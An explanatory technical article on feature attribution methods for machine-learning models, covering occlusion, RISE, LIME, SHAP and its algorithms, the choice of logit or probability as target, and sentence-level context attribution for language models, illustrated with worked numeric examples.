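# Feature attribution methods (LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients) and how they differ from training-example influence

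## What does a feature attribution tell you?

A feature attribution method explains a trained machine-learning model's output for one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution to that output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or patches of pixels, and the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. For a loan application, the parts are columns such as income and age. The best-known methods are LIME and Grad-CAM, which date from 2016, and integrated gradients and SHAP, which followed in 2017. Developers use them for debugging. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, also suggests a medical use. If a network makes diagnoses from scans, an attribution could show the doctor which part of the scan led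 to the diagnosis.

### The model, the input and the scores

Feature attribution concerns only prediction, the stage after training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a dataset. The result is a function f with fixed parameters, and prediction means computing f(x) for an input x. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places feature attribution at the prediction stage, where it examines f without changing the parameters. An attribution therefore requires little more than the ability to run f and, for some methods, to take its derivatives. The training data are used, if at all, as typical inputs for comparison.

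A *feature* is one part of the input that receives a score. The analyst can choose to score single pixels or whole patches. The *target* is the single number to explain. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, so the analyst has to pick one, usually the output for the predicted class. The *baseline* is a reference input, or a set of them, such as an all-black image or an average loan applicant. Choosing a baseline is a hard problem. Sundararajan and colleagues write the baseline as x′ and define an attribution as a vector (a1, …, an), in which ai is the contribution of feature i to f(x) relative to x′.

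The definition includes a baseline because blame involves a comparison. To say that a low income caused a refusal is to imagine the same application with a different income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how the choice of baseline matters, using the model f = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients give each feature ½. With the baseline (1, 0), they give x2 1 and x1 0, because only x2 differs between the baseline and the input. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and each attribution is correct for its baseline.

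Many of the methods aim for *completeness*, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the target at the input minus the target at the baseline. If income scores 0.3, the method has assigned income 0.3 units of the difference in output between this loan applicant and the baseline. This doesn't mean that a higher income would have moved the output by 0.3, much less that income makes people repay their loans. Sarpong and Commey consider confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misreading.

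Several methods rely on the *gradient*. In the linear model f = 2·x1 + 2·x2, the coefficient of x1 is 2, so raising x1 by one unit raises the output by 2, whatever the starting point. A neural network has no such constant coefficients, but at any given input each feature has a slope, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature rises by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. It describes the function only near that input, so a feature can have a slope of zero there even though it did much to raise the output. This happens when the output rises with the feature and then levels off.

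### One prediction or a whole dataset

The scores described so far concern one prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (*Explaining by Removing*, 2020) call this local explanation and distinguish it from global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour across a dataset. The claim that "age is the most important feature" in a model is global, and there is more than one way to arrive at it.

Averaging the sizes of local scores over every example gives a ranking of features for the whole model. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) did this with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. The model predicted the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features. A plot with one dot per person showed long tails for many medical test values, so a feature near the bottom of the ranking could still matter enormously for a few people.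 The ranking hid this because a feature that shifts one prediction in a hundred by 5 has the same average as one that shifts every prediction by 0.05, though the difference would matter to a doctor.

Another way is to measure how much each feature improves the model's predictions. *SAGE*, a method from *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), uses Shapley values to divide the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among the features. This can produce quite a different ranking. For example, if a model relies on a meaningless column, that column may change the predictions a lot without improving them. A high SAGE score also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley values can credit a feature that the model ignores if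 that feature correlates with one that matters.

### The choice of target changes the scores

SAGE explains a loss and ordinary SHAP explains a prediction, but either can be explained for a single input. A two-class classifier typically computes a raw score z, the *logit*, and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The *log loss*, used in training, is −ln p if the true label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A feature attribution can explain the logit, the probability or the log loss.

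If a model's logit is z = 2·x1 + 2·x2, moving from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) raises it by 4. The two features are interchangeable, so a method that treats them alike and satisfies completeness must attribute 2 to each.

| Target | At the baseline | At the input | Change | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 4 | +4 | +2 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.500 | 0.982 | +0.482 | +0.241 |
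| Log loss, true label 1 | 0.693 | 0.018 | −0.675 | −0.34 |
| Log loss, true label 0 | 0.693 | 4.018 | +3.325 | +1.66 |

The attribution methods largely agree on the logit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that on a linear model with a zero baseline, four other attribution methods, including integrated gradients, produce exactly the Shapley values. The agreement ends when the function is nonlinear, such as the probability. Occlusion, one of the four, resets a single feature to its baseline value and records the drop in the target. It gives each feature only 0.101 of the probability, because removing one feature still leaves a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.881.

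In the loss rows, a negative score means that the feature helped by reducing the loss. The sign depends on the label, so it can change even when the model and input stay the same. Without a label, there is no loss to explain. Some methods negate the loss so that helpful features get positive scores, as in the formulas that Covert and colleagues collect. Readers therefore have to check the convention before interpreting the scores.

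Explaining the loss is useful for finding out what has gone wrong. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures take, using the first year of a dataset of 147,000 procedures, and treated the next three years as if the model were in service. Two-thirds of the way through the dataset, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap wasn't noticeable in the model's overall error, but the share of the loss attributed to the "room 6" feature changed visibly when the labels were swapped. Using the same kind of plot for general anaesthesia, they found a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the electronic records. This was a retrospective study at one hospital system, with one planted error, but explaining the predictions alone could not have shown whether a feature that changed the output was also making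 it less accurate.

The choice between logit and probability is less obvious, and published advice conflicts. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, prefer the logit because probabilities saturate. In their example, the logit is x1 + x2 and the baseline is zero. At the input (50, 0), the probability is practically 1, and x1 gets the whole rise of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still practically 1, but each feature gets 0.25. The score of x1 on the probability has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled, so comparing probability scores between inputs can be misleading.

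With more than two classes, the logit has its own defect, because its gradient can change while every probability stays the same. Softmax turns the logits z1, …, zn into probabilities by dividing each e^(zi) by the sum of all these exponentials. If you add the same quantity t to every logit, the factor e^t cancels and the probabilities don't change. But t may depend on the input, and then the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of t. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) notes that one can change a logit's gradient arbitrarily in this way without affecting the loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) does this to an image classifier and applies Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heat maps. In the altered network, the maps computed from the logit no longer located the soccer ball in the picture,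 while the maps computed from the probability did not change.

That demonstration took deliberate tampering, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) argues that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. The argument is algebraic, and the paper does not measure how often this happens. In its formula, the slope of a class probability depends on the slopes of all the logits, so a feature that raises every logit at the same rate K has a slope of K on the logit and zero on the probability. The paper also shows that when the true class is c, with probability pc, the slope of the loss equals the slope of pc divided by −pc. At any one input, gradients of the loss and of the true class's probability therefore rank the features identically, with the signs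 reversed, but the gradient of the true class's logit alone does not determine either.

Lerma and Lucas therefore recommend probabilities in general, but make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM that depend only on the gradient at the input. When a prediction is nearly certain, the gradient of the probability is close to zero. In the two-feature example above, the slope at (1, 1) is 2 for the logit and 0.035 for the probability. Shrikumar and colleagues use logits, but subtract each feature's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to each class. For gradients, this removes the problem with t, because t is in every logit and therefore in their mean, so the subtraction cancels it. A two-class model with a single logit does not have this problem, because the probability determines the logit. So the logit seems a reasonable default for two classes, and for more than two, the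 mean-subtracted version or the difference between two logits is safer than one raw logit.

Leaving the target unstated is hard to defend. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) argues that attribution methods generally do not distinguish clearly between logits and probabilities. The issue also arises with language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) scores a language model's internal components instead of its input features, uses the logit as its target, and acknowledges that it therefore misses components that suppress an answer.

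### A small example to carry through

An example from a remark by Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the methods differ better than a case with two interchangeable features, which is too easy to separate them. The function is f = min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so there is one unit of output to explain.

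If x1 is the number of bicycle frames and x2 is the number of pairs of wheels, one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle. A second frame would add a bicycle, while a fourth pair of wheels would add nothing, which is a reason to give x1 all the credit. But a frame without wheels isn't a bicycle, which is a reason to give x2 a share. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that two well-founded methods divide the credit differently here, and they call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Later sections compute each method's answer.

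### Four groups of methods

| Group | How a score comes about | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input | Hide or alter features, run the model again and record how the target moves | Occlusion, LIME |
| Share out by Shapley values | Treat the features as players in a cooperative game and average what each adds over all orders of joining | SHAP and its variants |
| Integrate gradients | Add up the slopes of the target along a path from the baseline to the input | Integrated gradients |
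| Pass scores back through layers | Start at the target and work backwards through the network towards the input | Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT |

These groups overlap. SHAP also has to run the model on altered inputs, and Covert and colleagues place it with LIME, occlusion and others in a class of 26 methods that work by removing features. They find that three choices specify a method in this class: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it condenses the results into scores. Zhang and colleagues use three groups and note that LIME would fit in two of them. The four groups here are based on how the scores are computed. Sarpong and Commey insist that no attribution is free of assumptions, and they want authors to report those assumptions together with the heat map or ranking.

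All these methods take the function f as given and score the parts of its input. Training-example influence methods instead score the examples in the training data, to identify which ones produced f's behaviour.

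## How do occlusion and LIME measure importance by changing the input?

The simplest way to find out whether a model uses part of its input is to hide that part and run the model again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to learn whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label was "tennis ball".

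Occlusion scores each part of an input as f(x) minus the output for the same input with that part hidden. In the bicycle example, f = min(x1, x2) and the input is (1, 3). Hiding either feature means resetting it to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, although the output is only 1 higher than when both features are 0, because each feature gets full credit for a bicycle that needs both.

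Occlusion instead underestimates importance when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", and either word alone is enough for a negative classification. Hiding only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero.

Occlusion requires one run of the model for each position of the square, as Fleuret notes in *Visualizing the processing in the input*. On a 224-pixel image, a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction, so the model runs 441 times.

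### Hiding many parts at random

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many regions at once. To make each mask, it draws a coarse 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by the mask. It avoids switching single pixels on and off because small pixel changes can greatly change a classifier's output, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. After thousands of masks, it scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that left that pixel visible.

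In the bicycle example, with each feature visible half the time, RISE gives both features a score of 0.5. A third feature that doesn't affect the model's output, such as a bell, would score 0.25, because the average output is 0.25 whether or not the bell is visible. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one standard image network and 8,000 for another, and they acknowledge that the maps can still be noisy. RISE is still useful as a control because it needs no access to the network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE, with 4,000 masks per image, to check whether methods that use the internals are any more faithful than one that doesn't.

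### LIME, step by step

For text and images, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides parts of the input at random, but then fits a simple model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for any classifier that one can run.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand. A text becomes a set of words, and an image becomes a set of superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. A vector z′ of ones and zeros records which parts are on. The model itself may work with something much less readable, such as numerical word embeddings.
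2. Make altered copies of the input by switching off random parts. The number of parts that stay on is random too. A word that is off disappears from the text, and a superpixel that is off turns grey.
3. Run f on each altered copy z and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The formula, called the proximity kernel, is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and ordinary Euclidean distance for images.
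5. Select K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression to those K parts. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g is the surrogate model. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over the altered copies, and Ω(g) is 0 if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so steps 5 and 6 approximate the solution.

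Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies this to a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the altered copies the chapter lists, the probability stays at 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and drops to 0.17 when it is missing. LIME gives "channel!" a large positive coefficient and gives the other words it reports a coefficient of zero. For a harmless comment, every coefficient is zero because the prediction stays the same no matter which words are removed.

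Hiding several parts of an input together can identify important parts that occlusion misses by hiding one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words an explanation should identify. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect on the prediction.

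### The kernel changes the answer

The bicycle example has only four masks, so LIME can use all of them without sampling. The table compares a fit that weights the masks equally with one that halves a mask's weight for each feature that is off. The kernel formula gives the second set of weights if D is the Euclidean distance between on/off vectors and σ² is about 1.44.

| Frames (x1) | Wheels (x2) | f | Equal-weight fit | Weight in second fit | Second fit |
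|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.889 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.222 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.222 |
| off | off | 0 | −0.25 | 1/4 | −0.444 |

With equal weights, the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5) and the intercept is −0.25. With the second set of weights, the coefficients are (0.667, 0.667) and the intercept is −0.444. Neither fit reproduces f at any of the four masks, because no straight-line formula can express "both are necessary". The second pair of coefficients sums to 1.333, although the output rose by 1.

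As the kernel narrows further, only the full input and the copies missing one feature keep noticeable weight, and the coefficients approach (1, 1), the values occlusion gives. In this sense, occlusion is LIME with an extremely narrow kernel. Another kernel makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, but Sarpong and Commey point out that LIME's exponential kernel doesn't satisfy the Shapley axioms.

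None of these fits gives frames a larger coefficient than wheels, even though there are more wheels than needed. The masks only switch a feature between its value and zero, so the results would be the same for the input (1, 1). For tabular data, LIME usually varies the numbers themselves instead. With a narrow enough kernel around (1, 3), every copy with meaningful weight has fewer frames than pairs of wheels, and the fit would give x1 a coefficient of 1 and x2 a coefficient of 0. So the way LIME alters the input can matter as much as the kernel.

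Choosing the kernel width is also a practical problem for tabular data. According to Molnar, the standard Python implementation sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, with no clear justification for the 0.75. His chapter shows that, for one prediction, changing the width can turn a positive effect into a negative one. He advises trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense, though he admits this is unsatisfying. This approach also tends to favour explanations that the analyst already expected.

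### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known result in the LIME paper concerns a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the test messages correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

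They then tested the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected for each side, and its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the meaningless words by hand, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). Someone who relied on test accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The paper also reports experiments in which people used explanations to help them choose between the two. The example is convincing because the word count and the web pages are evidence independent of LIME, whose scores alone would have been only a reason to look further.

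Ribeiro and colleagues also name two limits. First, the parts may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels will explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, if f is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no sparse linear model that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well g fits the altered copies and reporting this with the explanation. In the bicycle example, the equal-weight fit accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the output, so the two scores miss some of what the model does.

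### Why repeated runs differ

A text of 50 words has more than a quadrillion possible masks, and LIME typically tries only a few thousand, so two runs fit g to different samples. Suppose that a run on the bicycle example draws eight equally weighted masks: both features on three times, only the frames once, only the wheels twice, and neither twice. The coefficients are then 0.643 for the frames and 0.429 for the wheels, although the two features are interchangeable in this set-up. Selecting K features makes the problem worse, because a small difference in the sample can replace one feature with another. If K is 1, the explanation from this run includes only the frames, but it would include only the wheels if the counts for "only the frames" and "only the wheels" were swapped.

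Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary by running it 100 times on the same input. In one experiment, they generated data with eight features and six regions, where only three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and recorded LIME's top three features for one point per region. These features varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME also tended to pick the features that divided the data into regions instead of the three that determined the label locally. When they sampled ten times closer to one of these points, LIME picked the local features.

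This second fault is systematic, so more samples would not fix it. But the comparison assumes that the forest had learned the rule behind the labels, and it may have learned it only partly.

Other cases in the same study were stable. When explaining how a classifier labeled one message as electronics or cryptography, LIME repeatedly chose the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For a model that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, in 50 runs on each of two people. Instability depends on the model and the input, and the practical way to detect it is to repeat the run without fixing the random seed, since a fixed seed hides it.

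Drawing more samples or averaging over several runs reduces the random variation. Drawing the copies directly from the intended neighbourhood avoids running the model on copies to which the kernel gives almost no weight. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin propose an optimisation procedure in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* that tunes the kernel width automatically. This makes the choice of width reproducible, but it is still a choice about which inputs count as near.

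### Which sentences produced a language model's answer?

The same approach now helps to explain answers that language models base on documents in their prompts. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of the context as a feature. It deletes random sets of sentences and computes the probability that the model would still write its original answer. The lasso then fits a linear model to the logit of this probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), and gives each sentence a coefficient. The logit suits a linear fit better than the probability because it has no upper or lower limit. To explain a single statement in the answer, the method uses the probability of that statement given the text before it.

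ContextCite differs from asking a model to cite its sources. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite can still identify the sentence that led to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

Each run of a language model is expensive, so the number of runs matters more here than for a small classifier.

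| Method | Setting | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel square, steps of 8 pixels, 224-pixel image | 441 |
| RISE | Image | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| LIME | Product reviews in the original paper | 15,000 |
| Deleting one sentence at a time | Context of 98 sentences | 98 |
| ContextCite | The same context | 32 |

ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are sentences because only a few sentences usually matter, and the lasso favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single deletions in tests on two models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. These tests measured how well the scores predict the effects of deleting sentences, which is the same thing the surrogate is trained to predict. ContextCite has no proximity kernel, and its random deletions remove half of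 the context on average, so the scores describe the model's behaviour on half-empty contexts as much as on the full one.

Assuming that only a few sentences matter may be less safe in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with AI agents that had a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs. When there are fewer runs than sentences to score, many sets of scores fit the data equally well, and the lasso returns one with many zeros. A sentence may therefore score zero because the lasso dropped it, even if the model used it.

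Recent work tries to reduce the computation further. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose each deletion instead of choosing at random, and report up to 30% fewer model queries at equal or better quality. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model to imitate the language model and measures how deleting a sentence changes the separate model's score. One of its tests, on 769 prompts, checks whether the sentence with the user's question ranks first, as a reader would expect. A first-place ranking doesn't establish that the original model relied most on that sentence.

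In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that surrogates have no accuracy guarantees and can fail when pieces of context interact. They instead estimate the effect of deleting each token on its own, for all tokens together. Their algorithm gives each token a continuous variable that gradually suppresses the model's attention to it. A backward pass gives the first-order effects of all these variables at once, and random combinations of them provide estimates of the higher-order effects. For the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates, the algorithm deletes the token and runs the model again.

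The number of calls grows in proportion to √(ln(1/ε))/ε, where ε is the acceptable error, and does not depend on the length of the prompt. However, each call takes more compute than an ordinary run, the method needs gradients, and the guarantee holds only if the higher-order effects shrink quickly enough. Liaw and colleagues found this kind of shrinkage in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but larger models remain to be checked. Even perfect estimates would miss redundant information, as occlusion does. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, deleting one changes nothing, so both score zero, whereas an equal-weight surrogate would give each half the credit.

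## How does SHAP share out a prediction among features?

Occlusion credited the frames and the wheels with a whole bicycle each, although there was only one. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) avoids this double counting with a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how a team should divide what it earns together.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The function v(S) gives the profit when the set S of employees is present. An employee's marginal contribution is the profit with that employee minus the profit without, and it depends on who else is there. The Shapley value averages it over every order in which the employees could arrive. For n players,

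φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the fraction of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

In the bicycle example, the players are the features and v(S) is min(x1, x2) with absent features set to 0. There are only two orders:

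| Order of joining | Frames add | Wheels add |
|---|---|---|
| Frames, then wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels, then frames | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires. A bell would add nothing in either order and would score 0, whereas RISE gave it 0.25. The rule also fixes occlusion's problem with the review containing both "awful" and "terrible". Whichever word is added first produces the negative classification, so each gets half the credit instead of none. But the spare wheels still make no difference, as with LIME's on/off masks.

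### From games to predictions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods, including LIME, all produce explanations of the same form:

g(z′) = φ0 + φ1·z′1 + … + φn·z′n.

As in LIME, z′ records which features are on. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, proved that an explanation of this form has three properties they considered desirable, including completeness, only if it uses Shapley values.

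Applying the rule to a model requires a value for v(S), but most models can't run with some of their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. φ0 is the expected output when no features are known, and the SHAP values add up to the actual prediction minus φ0. In practice, software often fills in the missing features from a set of baselines while ignoring the features that are present, which can create unrealistic combinations. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

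Suppose the baselines for the bicycle example are two earlier days in the workshop, one with no parts and one with two frames and two pairs of wheels. The average output is 1 bicycle. Today's stock of one frame and three pairs of wheels also makes 1 bicycle, so the scores must sum to zero. Knowing only today's frames gives an expected output of 0.5, the average of min(1, 0) and min(1, 2). Knowing only today's wheels gives 1, the average of min(0, 3) and min(2, 3). Averaging over the two orders, the frames score −0.25 and the wheels +0.25. The negative score means that having one frame, compared with the number on the earlier days, lowers the expected output, not that frames prevent bicycles.

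### How the algorithms avoid trying every subset

Computing Shapley values exactly from the formula requires v(S) for all 2^n subsets of the n features. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, and with 30 more than a billion. If each v(S) is an average over 100 baselines, each subset takes 100 model runs.

*Permutation sampling* uses a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each order, it starts with every feature absent, switches them on one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. This takes n + 1 evaluations of v and gives one marginal contribution for every feature. In the bicycle example, each order credits the whole bicycle to the part that joins last, giving (0, 1) or (1, 0). After 100 random orders, the estimate for each part is typically within about 0.05 of ½. The method works for any model, and its only error relative to the chosen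 v is sampling noise.

*KernelSHAP* also works for any model, but it uses a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the regression return Shapley values. A mask with k of n features on gets the weight

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of masks with k features on. There is no penalty on large coefficients. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so the fit has to match the model exactly at both.

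In the bicycle example, matching the empty mask means φ0 = 0, and matching the full mask means φ1 + φ2 = 1. The other two masks each have an output of 0 and a weight of 1/(2·1·1) = ½. The regression therefore minimises ½·φ1² + ½·(1 − φ1)², which is smallest at φ1 = ½, so φ2 is ½ too.

The equal-weight LIME fit happened to match the Shapley values for two necessary parts, but it doesn't for three. If the bicycle also needs a chain, the equal-weight fit gives each part ¼, while the Shapley value of each part is ⅓. KernelSHAP's weights also follow a different pattern from LIME's. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to a mask with only one feature on or only one off, and about 0.0014 to a mask with five on. LIME's kernel gives nearly empty masks the least weight.

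The exact regression still needs every mask, so KernelSHAP runs it on a sample of them. According to Lundberg and Lee, KernelSHAP needs fewer model runs than the older sampling method for similar accuracy. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds terms for combinations of features to the regression, then converts the result back into Shapley values. The extra terms let the regression follow the model more closely, but *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) points out that the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of terms.

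*TreeSHAP* doesn't need to sample subsets because it uses the structure of decision trees. A tree sends an input through a series of questions to a leaf, which holds a number, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. If an input and a baseline would take the same branch at a question, it doesn't matter there whether the feature is present. If they would take different branches, the leaves on the input's branch can be reached only when the feature is present, and those on the baseline's branch only when it is absent.

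Suppose a leaf with value c requires r features to be present and l to be absent. Each of the r features completes the requirements in (r − 1)!·l!/(r + l)! of all orders, so it receives that fraction of c. Each of the l features breaks the requirements in r!·(l − 1)!/(r + l)! of all orders, so it receives minus that fraction of c. Adding these amounts over all leaves and trees gives the exact Shapley values. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) derive a general form of this calculation in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* and show that its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees. In a tree that checks for frames and then for wheels, only the leaf for inputs with both has a nonzero value. There r = 2 and l = 0, so each part receives 1!·0!/2! = ½.

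*DeepSHAP* computes SHAP values for small components of a neural network and combines them in one backward pass. For each component, it divides each input's SHAP value by that input's difference from its baseline to get a multiplier, then multiplies the multipliers along each path back to the features. The result is exact if the network is linear and approximate otherwise.

The bicycle example shows how large the error can be. A network can compute min(x1, x2) as x2 − max(0, x2 − x1). Between the baseline and the input (1, 3), x2 − x1 and max(0, x2 − x1) both rise from 0 to 2, so DeepSHAP treats the max unit as passing its input on unchanged. The formula becomes x2 − (x2 − x1) = x1, which gives the frames a score of 1 and the wheels 0. But with frames and no wheels, x2 − x1 is −1 and the max unit outputs 0, where the linear version would output −1. If the minimum were itself one of the network's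 components, DeepSHAP could solve it exactly and give each part ½. The scores therefore depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

| Algorithm | Models | How it saves work | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Any | Samples orders | In the usual form, absent features are independent of those present |
| KernelSHAP | Any | Fits a regression to sampled masks | The same independence, or a model that is linear enough to use average values |
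| TreeSHAP | Tree ensembles | Adds exact contributions from the leaves | Absent features take their values from the baselines |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Combines components in a backward pass | Independent features, and components that combine linearly |

### Summaries of a whole dataset

Rankings of features for a whole model use each feature's average absolute SHAP value, because signed values tend to cancel out when averaged. For example, in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature i is wi·(xi − the average of xi), where wi is its coefficient. For every feature, this averages to zero over the dataset used to compute the average of xi.

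Plotting the scores for one feature against its values preserves more information. In a linear model the points lie on a straight line, and a curve indicates a nonlinear effect. If people of the same age have very different scores for age, the effect of age depends on other features. Chen and colleagues plot local scores this way for a tree ensemble that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

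SAGE divides a model's predictive performance among its features, using a different game from SHAP. Its v(S) is the reduction in average loss over the dataset when the model is given the features in S. Suppose x1 and x2 are each −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability. The correct answer is always x1, but the model predicts x1 + x2. Features the model isn't given are set to their average value, 0.

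| Features known | Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | x1 | 0 |
| x2 | x2 | 2 |
| Both | x1 + x2 | 1 |

Adding x1 reduces the error by 1 and adding x2 increases it by 1, whichever is added first, so their SAGE values are +1 and −1 respectively. The SHAP values for the model's predictions are always −1 or +1 for both features, so average absolute SHAP value would rank them equally. This ranking would correctly show that both features move the predictions by the same amount, but not that x2 makes the predictions worse.

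### Interactions between features

Two models can have identical Shapley values but behave in opposite ways. The bicycle needs both parts, while the review needs only one of its two negative words. The *interaction* between two features measures this difference and equals v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
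|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames and wheels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| "awful" and "terrible" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | −1 |

A positive interaction means the features have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means they are partly redundant. When there are other features, an interaction index repeats the calculation with different sets of them present and averages the results. Thies and colleagues describe a family of these indices that differ in how they weight the sets.

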